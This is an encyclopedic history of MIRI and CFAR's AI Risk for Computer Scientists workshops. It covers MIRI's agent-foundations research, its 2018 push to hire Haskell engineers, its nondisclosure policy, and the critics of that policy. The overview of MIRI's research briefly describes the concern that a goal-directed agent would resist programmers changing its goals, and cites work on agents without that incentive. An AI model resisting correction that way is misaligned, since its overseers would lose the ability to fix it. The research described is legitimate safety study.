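# The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and MIRI's hiring of engineers, 2017–2020

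## MIRI, CFAR and their workshops before 2018

The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS) were free residential workshops for programmers, mathematicians and other technical people. Two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, ran them together from February 2018 to early 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the theory of making advanced AI safe, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught techniques for reasoning and making decisions. Attendees spent about four days on both subjects, and MIRI used the workshops to look for engineers to hire. CFAR had grown out of MIRI. When the workshops began, the two organisations shared an office and had been running a summer programme together since 2015 for people with a talent for mathematics.

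### The alignment problem and MIRI's research

MIRI worked on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. MIRI's research update of November 2018, published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, illustrates the difficulty with human evolution. Natural selection kept whatever helped human ancestors pass on their genes, but the brains it produced do not aim at passing on genes. They aim at things that used to go along with it, so modern people eat ice cream, play video games and use birth control. Engineers who train an AI system are in roughly the position of natural selection. They repeatedly adjust the system, keep the changes that raise its score on some measure, and end up with a system that scores well for reasons they did not choose and cannot easily see. It may have acquired the goal they had in mind or another goal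 that produced the same behaviour in training, and the engineers may not find out which until the two goals lead to different behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught AI researcher, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original mission, according to the wiki chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In practice, it spent several years writing about the dangers of AI, talking to influential intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research.

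Most of that research was called agent foundations, after an agenda MIRI published in 2014. Textbook theories of decision-making treat the decision-maker as separate from the problem, as a chess player is separate from the board. A real AI system would be part of the world it was reasoning about. It would be smaller than that world and so could not hold a complete model of it, it would sometimes have to reason about itself, and its own parts might work against each other. Agent foundations was an attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner in that position should form beliefs and make decisions.

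Logical uncertainty is a good example of the questions this raised. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every provable statement, so a reasoner who followed it exactly would already know every theorem, which no one does. Someone who has to bet on a distant digit of pi, with no time to compute it, will sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten, although the digit is already fixed. The problem is to find the rules such probabilities should follow when a statement is already true or false but would take too much computation to check. Four of the five results that MIRI chose as its best work of 2015 and 2016 dealt with this problem. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

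Other problems in the area concerned control. By default, an agent with a goal has a reason to resist programmers who want to change that goal, since the change would make the original goal harder to achieve. One project in the 2015 grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, set out to build toy models of an agent without that incentive. Its abstract compares the search for formal foundations to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 rocket equation, which describes rockets under ideal conditions and was a useful step towards understanding real ones. Soares made a similar point about MIRI's work. Solutions to these problems were meant to clarify the concepts so that whoever later built a safe AI system could understand the problem properly, though they would not directly show how to build one.

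The nature of MIRI's research largely explains whom it employed. The work consisted of inventing definitions and proving theorems about them, in an area with no textbooks and little agreement on which questions mattered, and it required hardly any software. Soares recalled that MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and that it used to insist on a very close fit in research taste. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave a similar description in 2016, when it was deciding whether to fund MIRI. It complained that MIRI had limited contact with academia and, apart from one recent hire, "very little hands-on experience with machine learning".

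Open Philanthropy also made an unusual effort to assess the quality of the mathematics. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped review the five results, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce, without supervision, in one to three years. They thought the agenda especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for enough back-and-forth. The prediction came true, but that is little evidence about whether MIRI had made progress. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most favourable.

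The funder turned down the option of $1.5 million a year and recommended $500,000, still a large sum for an institute that spent about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy (2017) then renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. By then MIRI had begun to look beyond pure mathematics, having announced a second agenda in May 2016 on systems that resemble present-day machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes the problem as how to ensure that such systems "robustly act as intended". MIRI made its first hires for engineering positions in 2017.

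### CFAR and its ordinary workshop

CFAR grew out of training people for MIRI. In 2011 Anna Salamon was bringing new people into the institute and found that this involved a great deal of what she called rationality training, meaning practice in forming accurate beliefs in confusing situations and in achieving one's goals. She told Vice, in *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers*, that she came to think the exercises were worth developing in their own right. She ran a test workshop. Andrew Critch, who was finishing a PhD in mathematics at Berkeley, came as a participant, and halfway through she made him an instructor. Michael Smith, who had a doctorate in mathematics and science education, answered an advertisement, and Julia Galef heard about the project from friends. The four started offering classes in 2012, initially with money from MIRI.

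CFAR's standard offering was a residential workshop that lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900 per person, with scholarships for some. A New York Times reporter found 48 people, 36 of them participants, in one house in San Leandro, with twin mattresses on the floor as extra beds. Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016) reprints the passage. Nearly everyone was in their early to mid-20s. Many had heard of CFAR through co-workers at tech companies or through LessWrong, a blog about rationality and AI with close ties to Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, had recently begun to pay for mathematics and science students to attend.

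Participants started by writing a "bugs list" of things in their own lives and thinking that they wanted to fix, then spent the following days applying techniques to it. CFAR's current timetable gives a fair idea of the material, although it belongs to a recent revival and the classes before 2018 will have differed. Trigger-action planning is a way to change a habit by looking at what sets it off. Reference class forecasting, which comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts how a project will go from how similar projects went. The class on cruxes deals with disagreement. A crux is a reason for a belief that, if it turned out to be false, would lead the person to give up the belief. Participants learn to look for cruxes instead of piling up arguments for what they already think. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director in 2018, summed up much of this in one question: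 "Do you know what you're doing, and why you're doing it?" His full talk is Sabien (2018), in *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*.

CFAR counts about 60 of these workshops between 2012 and early 2020. When it asked alumni whether they were glad they came, they gave an average of 9.2 out of 10. Their life satisfaction was 0.17 standard deviations higher a year later, which is a small effect. CFAR also ran a randomised trial in which it admitted 50 people, let only 25 of them attend, and surveyed both groups and people close to them. Vice reported a statistically significant fall in neuroticism (the personality trait that covers anxiety and moodiness) among those who attended, and a weaker rise in their belief that they could reach their goals. With 25 people in each group, this is weak evidence. It also concerns mood and confidence, not whether attendees formed more accurate beliefs,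 which was half of Salamon's definition.

### Shared people and a shared summer programme

Salamon was the most obvious link between MIRI and CFAR. She was CFAR's executive director in 2016, and by 2018 she was its president and a member of MIRI's board. CFAR's website listed Yudkowsky as a curriculum consultant. One former staff member recalled that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort went to things other than serving MIRI, although instructors at ordinary workshops looked out for people who might suit MIRI, and a few programmes were meant expressly to steer people there.

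The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was the main one of these. CFAR ran the first over three weeks in July 2015 to make participants better at technical alignment research. Invited participants attended free. The organisers asked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. The program was a last-minute idea, and they made it conditional on finding at least 14 good participants. They thought they could not have planned such a program a year earlier, because people with strong mathematics had only just begun to take AI risk seriously.

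MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) credits the 2015 fellows programme with "multiple new hires" and invites applications for a shorter second edition, from 19 June to 3 July 2016, with free room and board. It describes a workshop on problem-solving and mathematical intuition, a crash course in MIRI's research, and a retreat where staff and possible collaborators could get to know each other by working on open problems. An employer learns much more about a candidate from two weeks of shared work than from an interview, especially if the employer cares about research taste. The programme stayed mathematical, and once AIRCS was running, the organisers recommended the summer programme to people interested in the problems of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, and AIRCS to people who leaned towards computer science.

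### The 2016 workshop for machine-learning students

CFAR had tried to train AI students before AIRCS. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave out its first round of AI safety grants, and the list in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes $111,757 for Salamon under conferences and education. In the proposal, as Kumar (2016) reproduces it in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, CFAR argued that AI researchers need to reason well about the risks of AI, but that even people with very high IQs are subject to cognitive biases, some of which are especially likely to distort judgement about alignment. It added that leaders in the young field had found studying these biases and practising against them crucial to their progress. CFAR therefore proposed to train 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, and to stay in touch with them afterwards.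 The weak point of the argument is the claim about the leaders' experience, because those leaders already agreed with CFAR about both rationality and AI.

The workshop took place in September 2016 under the name "CFAR for ML" (machine learning). Participants got most of a standard CFAR workshop, followed by an extra day of discussion about alignment.

A participant later took this event for an early AIRCS workshop, and Salamon corrected him. She called it a one-off experiment that the grant had paid for. MIRI had not helped to run it, whereas it ran AIRCS jointly with CFAR, about nine times a year by her count. The AIRCS workshops also had a slightly different team and spent more time on AI risk, or on the biases that seem to come up when people discuss it. They were smaller, with about 15 participants "instead of 23", to allow more one-to-one conversation. (If the 23 refers to the September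 event, it drew about half the students in the proposal.) She granted that he might well have had most of the same impressions at a recent AIRCS workshop, and that from a distance all of CFAR's workshops perhaps looked alike. He replied that much of what he had read about AIRCS sounded familiar. They can both be right, because the classes and the house, which a participant would notice, had changed less than who ran the workshop and what they hoped to get out of it.

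Meanwhile, CFAR was moving towards AI. In December 2016, three months after the workshop, Salamon published *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR hoped to reach, among others, students from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their careers and money. It also hoped to reach "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works even in a domain as confusing as AI safety. Zolayvar (2016) summed up the change as a move from a "cause-neutral" mission, favouring no particular problem, to a mission partly about AI safety. Salamon was unhappy with that summary and offered her own, "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say it.

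### Dates, 2017–2020

- **1 December 2017:** MIRI opens its annual fundraiser and announces a goal of about ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers.
- **27 December 2017:** MIRI reports that donations have passed the highest of its three targets, $1.25 million.
- **February 2018:** MIRI and CFAR begin the AIRCS workshops.
- **November 2018:** MIRI publishes its case for hiring engineers to work on new, software-based research, and explains why it will keep the results private by default.
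- **Late 2019 and early 2020:** The last AIRCS workshops take place, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*.

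## The 2018 plan to hire programmers for unpublished research

When MIRI raised money to hire software engineers in December 2017, it told donors little about what the engineers would do. MIRI (2017) promised a stronger push to try out research ideas in working code, and warned that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work". MIRI explained the plan more fully on 22 November 2018, in the research update that Soares signed. Several staff members had written it together, and Soares noted that he endorsed all of it and that many of the ideas were his. MIRI used the update to recruit programmers for the new work and to explain why it would keep the details private.

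### Deconfusion

Both parts of the argument depend on what MIRI called deconfusion. Soares defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that eight equals zero. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

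In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor worked out concepts that remove the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if their members pair off with nothing left over. Suppose we add eight apples to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The apples can pair with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on for ever. Nothing is left over, so eight plus infinity is infinity. The mistake is in the subtraction. Removing all the whole numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8 leaves eight, and both remove infinitely many. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, so the child's second step is not allowed.

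Soares pointed out that by the age of 20 he was no longer confused about infinity, although he was a much weaker mathematician than Cantor. It may take exceptional people to clear up a confusion, but they can then pass the result on to almost anyone. Soares also gave the example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes with correct intuitions about electromagnetism that he could not put into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and expressed them in a few equations. Soares thought something similar had happened with AI risk. In 1998 serious people, including some of his colleagues, said things about it that now sound confused, such as that one could always unplug a dangerous machine. Twenty years later a 14-year-old could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

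Soares thought the field was still confused about the alignment problem. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reasons about a board and its stones, so nobody needs to fear that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some alignment difficulties seem to start only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say exactly what that means. He had no precise account, for example, of why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits is in some sense a model of reality and a chessboard is not. He was also unsure how to define "optimization", roughly the search for whatever scores best by some standard, without lapsing into nonsense.

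Bensinger (2018) linked the update on the LessWrong forum in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and John Maxwell argued in the comments that MIRI used "optimization" for two different things. In machine learning, it usually means finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent that changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common beyond the name and that MIRI was confusing itself by conflating them. Whether or not he was right, readers can offer this kind of correction only on work that a research group publishes.

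Deconfusion also explains why MIRI's output could look so thin. Salamon, quoted in the update, said that without the concept MIRI's efforts would strike her "as mostly inane", but that with it she saw a group taking "a straight shot at what looks like the critical thing". Outsiders who doubted that such confusions existed, or that a small group could clear them up by thinking hard, had little reason to be interested in the rest of the plan.

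### The three themes

Soares described the new research directions in terms of three themes, without giving technical details. These directions grew out of separate ideas by him, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had begun the predecessor of this work about three years earlier. All the directions involved building software systems to test the researchers' intuitions, along with the infrastructure to do so quickly and repeatedly.

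One theme was new foundations for optimization. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures the error in the network's answers, calculates which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce it, makes the changes, and repeats. The method works on a huge range of tasks, but the resulting networks are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Soares did not expect it to match existing machine learning on speed or convenience. He conceded that many attempts of this kind are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he thought MIRI's had a chance.

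Charlie Steiner, another commenter on LessWrong, doubted that a change of foundations would do much, because a system that recognises cats has to be complicated whatever its builders make it from. He suggested that they might hide the complexity by assembling the system from reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. MIRI may have had a good answer, but it could not have given it in full without describing the research.

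Work on transparent cognition faced an old trade-off. In "good old-fashioned AI", people write down facts and rules as symbols. Other people can read such a program, but it does badly at tasks like vision, where nobody knows how to write the rules down. Neural networks handle vision well, but they spread what they have learned over many numbers that mean little individually. MIRI hoped to find parts of thinking that a person could follow as thinking, without returning to hand-written rules or ignoring what happens below the level of symbols.

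The remaining theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper than" those that researchers had previously put into computational environments. Soares gave no example, but elsewhere in the update he said the work might help to answer whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimization goes on inside an optimizer. Natural selection is an optimizer that produced brains with goals of their own. A developer who could limit the optimization inside a training process would be less likely to create a powerful goal-seeking system by accident.

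As evidence that the work was productive, Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which came from the agent foundations agenda, while he was working mainly on the new directions. The problem is that an AI system that builds a successor should be able to check that the successor will pursue the same goals. The obvious check is a proof, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. A machine that relies on proof therefore cannot fully trust a successor that reasons by the same rules, and each generation would have to use weaker rules than the one before. Soares promised a paper on his solution "soon" and then corrected this to "eventually", and a year later it had not appeared.

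He guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider the work of academic interest only. He acknowledged that the evidence that it reduced confusion was mostly abstract arguments, with weak support from working demonstrations.

### Haskell and type theory

MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language more popular with academics than with companies, and its staff often thought about the code in terms of type theory. Soares said this was because MIRI wanted high-level theory that would let people reason coherently about the systems they built.

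Haskell is a functional language, so its programs consist mainly of functions in the mathematical sense. Given the same input, such a function always returns the same output and changes nothing else. A programmer can therefore study each function separately and combine the conclusions, much as a mathematician combines lemmas. In most popular languages, by contrast, one line of code can change a stored value that distant parts of the program rely on, so a reader cannot be sure what a line does without knowing what has happened elsewhere.

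Every piece of a Haskell program also has a type, a label for the kind of thing it is, such as a whole number or a list of names. Before the program runs, a program called the compiler checks that the types fit together and rejects the code if they do not. A programmer can also work out some of what a function can and cannot do from its type alone. For example, a function that accepts a list of any kind of thing and returns a list of the same kind may reorder, drop or repeat items, but it cannot make up a new one, because it has no information about what the items are.

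Type theory takes the idea further and treats types as statements and programs as proofs. A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B is a proof that A implies B, so a type checker that accepts the function has checked the proof. Specialised proof software works this way. Haskell's checker is less strict, because it accepts programs that run forever without producing a result, and such a program can appear to prove anything. Programming in Haskell still encourages this way of thinking, which suited MIRI, where many people liked formal logic.

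Soares tried to attract programmers by telling them that they would get clear answers to questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?", whereas agent foundations researchers could work for months without knowing whether they were getting anywhere. Code could pass both checks and be irrelevant to aligning an AI system, so the senior researchers still had to judge its relevance.

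### Why MIRI thought it could use engineers

Soares claimed that progress had become "more scalable in researcher hours". Previously an extra employee helped only if they could find good questions in a field that offered little guidance, and few people could. By 2018 MIRI believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to its research progress. Someone with a theoretical idea could have an engineer build software to test it, then revise the idea based on the result. MIRI had already observed in its 2017 appeal that this made hiring easier, because it could hire people to implement experiments as well as researchers who could work very independently.

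Soares also thought that the next steps were clearer in the new work than in agent foundations, so MIRI could be less strict about research taste. In 2017 MIRI had particularly wanted engineers with machine-learning experience, but in 2018 applicants did not need this, a doctorate or previous research.

Still, Soares warned that people who were not excited by logical inductors, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, or by functional decision theory, its theory of rational choice, would probably not be excited by the new work either. That would rule out many good programmers. Engineers also could not replace the few people whose ideas the software was meant to test. If those ideas were poor, hiring more engineers would only have helped MIRI find this out sooner, which could have been worth the money but was less than Soares hoped for.

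MIRI also felt some urgency, because it considered advanced AI a likely cause of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was moving. It had more money than before as well.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Soares said he was describing his own thinking, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

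His main worry was that alignment research might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He compared two mathematical ideas to show why this was hard to predict. Computers store most numbers in rounded form, and the rounding errors can build up. Interval arithmetic keeps track of these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, it might give bounds of 1.41 and 1.5 for the square root of a number between 2 and 2.25. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. He thought that if alignment research produced insights like that, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible, since they would help developers make AI safer without making it more powerful.

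Probability theory is the opposite case. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it cannot recognise a cat by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. A successful theory of how to aim an optimizer might similarly give other people ideas for stronger optimizers. Soares did not know which kind of insight MIRI would produce, and it can take years to find out what an idea leads to, so he favoured long delays.

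He acknowledged that this argument depends on timing. If deep learning was already close to general AI in 2018, MIRI's ideas would not have had time to influence how others built it, and secrecy would have protected very little. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares would not choose a policy that was safe only if little time remained.

Soares also argued that the policy helped researchers think. He reported that many of them flinched away from new ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues and consider the danger only when someone wanted to publish. This is testimony from a small group that already worried about dangerous ideas, and MIRI gave no measurements. David Manheim,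 commenting on LessWrong, found the problem familiar from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because it could draw the attention of those who might carry them out. He agreed that keeping thought and conversation apart has a cost.

Soares also gave more ordinary reasons for not publishing. Writing takes time, and he doubted that half-finished ideas were of much use to anyone. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the research was for. Machine-learning engineers did not use logical induction, and MIRI had never expected them to. He also thought that researchers concentrate better when they are not imagining an audience, and mentioned start-up founders who had found it useful to work in secret. Finally, MIRI could release a result later or share it with a few trusted groups, but it could not take back something it had published.

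### The five costs and the workshops

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers, since sharing less meant fewer chances to try out a collaboration. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere. It would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and remote scholars. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. He was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and he promised to work hard to offset part of the damage to recruitment. He wrote that MIRI would "probably" bear the rest in full.

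The update then advertised the jobs. Interested programmers could apply directly or talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruitment and could sometimes help skilled people take time off to study. They could also come to an AIRCS workshop if Shlegeris judged them likely to meet MIRI's technical standard. Soares described the workshops as a way for very capable computer scientists to think about AI risk together, whether or not they wanted a job, and as a good way to get a sense of MIRI's culture.

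Earlier in the update, Soares had recommended the workshops to readers who still did not see why existing concepts were inadequate for the alignment problem, so that they could discuss it in person. He knew that his writing often failed to get his views across, and that some people who came to agree with MIRI had needed months of contact with its ideas. Research papers reach such people slowly, and after 2018 there would be fewer papers. The workshops gave MIRI several days with each participant, and the staff could explain the problem without revealing their research on it.

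### The critics and MIRI's replies

The policy surprised people outside the field. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all its findings, in a discipline where researchers routinely post papers online before peer review. Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, thought the step useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about what happens when an organisation does this. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

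Donald Hobson made the most practical objection on LessWrong. He argued that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its work to learn the subject and find out whether they were any good at it. MIRI did not need to write formal papers for these students, he said, because dedicated ones would read rough notes. No one from MIRI answered in the discussion. Soares's general reply, in the update, was that outsiders had gained little from his writing so far. This does not really answer Hobson, because Soares had in mind established researchers who read a paper and missed its purpose, whereas a student might be willing to keep at it for years. Workshops could make up for some of the loss, but only for people who applied or were nominated.

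A commenter called TurnTrout planned a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does to its surroundings, and did not want to spend it rediscovering things that MIRI already knew. TurnTrout nevertheless understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might prove beneficial. Soares had already called the loss of collaboration with like-minded outsiders "a real cost" and invited them to get in touch or join. Ben Pace considered the policy a very bad strategy for outreach and building the field, but sensible for an institute whose only aim was to make research progress. MIRI saw it the same way. Soares had written that most people concerned about advanced AI were already trying to influence others, and that MIRI was better placed to work on the problem directly.

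The policy was more flexible in practice than the update suggested. MIRI (2019) directed readers of its newsletter to a comment in which Soares wrote that if all the researchers in a programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. The policy was meant to relieve those who felt uneasy of the pressure to decide too early. He added that machine-learning researchers had strong incentives to convince themselves that their work was safe to publish. Evan Hubinger's arrival prompted the comment. He had agreed with MIRI that his research would stay public, but he came with an agenda he had already written about in public. The engineers who came to work on the new directions did not obviously have that choice, because the ideas belonged to a programme that others had already decided to keep private.

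Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, was more critical. She argued in *Occupational Infohazards* that the practices hid the information people needed to judge whether the practices were necessary. She also recalled that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project, and to go to an executive instead. Soares, by contrast, recalled that the researchers themselves wanted closed projects and kept getting stuck on questions about privacy, and that he had offered to help anyone having trouble so that they could get back to work. Taylor left before the 2018 update, so their dispute is about the period in which the policy took shape. Her argument about hidden information applies equally to the later period, regardless of who set which rule, because an employee could check whether a secret was dangerous only by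 learning it.

Thomas Kwa saw a later version of the same problem on a small MIRI team where he worked from September 2022 to September 2023. In the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he recalled the team's worry that sharing its ideas might carry a fixed 15% chance of greatly helping others to build more powerful AI, even if the project failed. If the team's chance of a big success was 10%, success would have to do 1.5 times as much good as the leak did harm for the project to break even. If the chance was 1%, it would have to do 15 times as much. Kwa remarked that it is hard to tell 10% from 1% in such cases, though the decision depended on the difference. He thought Soares relied more on his own judgement than on any argument that the two of them could examine together. Kwa came to want less privacy once the team had concrete research directions, because it could then get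 comments by sharing only those.

### What an applicant could judge

A programmer considering a job at MIRI in 2018 had a similar difficulty, but with less information than outsiders had two years earlier, when they could at least read the work under assessment. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, called the twelve reviews "a very valuable record" of how experts responded. An applicant could still read the papers and form an opinion about agent foundations. If Soares was right that the new work appealed to the same taste, this was a good way to predict whether one would enjoy the job, though a poor way to find out whether the new research was succeeding. Outsiders can't tell whether an institute that doesn't publish its research is withholding good results or has none.

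Shlegeris, who did most of the technical interviews for engineers and also worked on the private research, told members of the effective altruism movement in November 2019 that there were many questions about the research he could not answer. The update contained few claims an outsider could check, and the clearest of them, the tiling agents result, depended on a paper that had not been published.

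Applicants could at least assess the people. They could ask MIRI's researchers why they thought AI was dangerous, press them on the weak points, and see whether they changed their minds when someone made a good objection. This was evidence about the researchers' judgement, which employees would have to trust when deciding which results were dangerous and which ideas deserved a year of programming. But clever and honest people sometimes spend years on research that comes to nothing, and pleasant company could make an applicant less alert to that possibility. Soares raised a similar worry. He invited readers who suspected that they might come round to MIRI's view over time to start exposing themselves to it now, provided the change would come from MIRI being right and not from everyone having "got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". He gave no method for telling the two apart, and programmers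 who accepted the invitation would have to do so while living in a house with the people who hoped to hire them.

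## A workshop at Bodega Bay

CFAR's house was a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, a town on the California coast two hours' drive from MIRI's office in Berkeley. The house was half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Participants flew to the Bay Area, met at the office and travelled up together. Most of them shared bedrooms. MIRI charged nothing for the workshop or lodging and paid for participants' travel from anywhere in the world.

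The organisers published only an outline of what went on there. The fullest description comes from Arthur Milchior, a French computer scientist who attended while applying to MIRI. He wrote partly from memory, and staff members and a speaker later corrected him on several points.

### How MIRI and CFAR ran the series

A few CFAR staff members started AIRCS as a fairly independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical support. A colleague who was leaving at the time remembered it as much like a CFAR workshop, but intended to connect people worried about AI risk with various circles of computer scientists, and to find some who might work on MIRI's projects. CFAR gradually put more effort into AIRCS, until it was one of CFAR's two or three most important activities. By December 2019 it took up about a third of staff time, according to CFAR (2019). Most of the instructors were current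 or former employees of CFAR or MIRI. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent some of its researchers. Shlegeris handled admissions, taught classes and led discussions on AI risk.

MIRI did not publish the cost of the workshops, but its 2018 spending gives a rough idea. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it had planned to spend about $2.8 million and spent just over $3.75 million. Of the extra $950,000 or so, about $300,000 went on a new office, $170,000 on internships and $54,000 on grants for people retraining in AI safety. That leaves around $425,000 for pay rises, visa lawyers and unplanned workshop spending. Unless MIRI spent less than planned on something else, the unplanned spending on the eight workshops was therefore at most about $53,000 each, or roughly $3,000 per participant. The full cost was higher, because the staff who taught also drew salaries and the original budget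 may have included some money for workshops.

MIRI ran eight workshops with CFAR in 2018 and eight in 2019, and MIRI (2019) expected to run ten in 2020. Salamon's figure of about nine a year fits 2018, when eight workshops took place in the eleven months from February. MIRI's web page gives the length as four days and its 2019 fundraising appeal gives 4.5. Milchior counted five nights and four days, so the extra half-day was probably for arriving or leaving. Salamon put the number of participants at about 15 and Milchior at about 20. At those sizes, the sixteen workshops would have had between 240 and 320 places, but fewer people attended because many came more than once.

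### Who came

MIRI looked for participants in communities whose ways of thinking seemed suited to the problem, giving functional programmers as its example. They were also the people most likely to be useful in its Haskell projects. In September 2018 the workshops were by invitation only, and MIRI (2018) described them as aimed at potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds. Anyone interested could email Shlegeris. By the research update two months later, admission depended on his judgement of applicants' technical ability.

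Despite the name, the workshops also accepted mathematicians, physicists and other people with strong technical skills. Milchior found that most participants were computer scientists and most of the others mathematicians, and he knew of an economist with a doctorate who was invited. Because participants didn't need to know the subject beforehand, they varied widely in how much they knew about AI risk. One was writing a doctoral thesis related to AI safety, and another could cite the relevant research papers from memory. Others had come out of curiosity, or to find out why effective altruists talked about AI so much.

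This suited an employer who wanted to meet good programmers, but it made the workshops harder to teach. The organisers pitched the classes so that beginners could follow, while the better-informed participants had conversations between classes that were too advanced for them. Milchior was surprised that the small talk was often much more technical than the programme. Much of it was about mathematics and programming languages, especially when Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer whom MIRI had hired, was in the room.

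### The timetable

Sessions lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks between them and longer breaks for lunch and dinner. The instructors split participants into two, three or four groups, so each class had between about four and ten people. They taught each class two to four times a day until everyone had taken it. They kept changing the groups so that everyone met everyone else over the four days. The classes were small enough for people to argue with the instructor, but some ran short of time and the instructors could not help every participant with the exercises.

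Caterers brought lunch and dinner, with plenty of vegan food. People went for walks and took a trip to the beach, and in the evenings they played games, hiked in the dark or talked. From time to time someone announced a two-minute clean-up and everyone tidied whatever was nearest. In two sessions, anyone could offer a class. One person lectured on quantum circuits and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and some people wrote Haskell together. Milchior offered an introduction to Anki, a flashcard program, but everyone preferred something else. There was a party on the last night.

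Some talks were only loosely about AI. One speaker described his failed attempt to simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. He blamed technical limits that he thought engineers could now overcome with funding. Milchior understood him to be glad that nobody had built such a model, since it might have hastened dangerous AI. The speaker later wrote that he had never held that view. He wished more neuroscientists worked on the worm, but had come to find work closer to AI safety more compelling.

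Some participants asked what the workshop was for, and Milchior heard several answers from the staff. They said that useful ideas might come from fields not yet connected to AI safety, so the field needed contact with many kinds of people. Some participants might also go on to work at MIRI or elsewhere. And if researchers ever needed many more people to work on the alignment problem, they could call on those who already knew the basic ideas.

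### The reasoning classes

Roughly half of the curriculum covered reasoning and half covered alignment, although Salamon said the later workshops had more on AI risk. The alignment half covered forecasting, possible research directions and different views of where the technical problems lay. It included approaches from outside MIRI, such as Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. In this scheme, a person works on hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI system, developers train a new system to imitate the whole team, and copies of the new system then help the person with harder questions. MIRI had published criticism of this idea in 2018.

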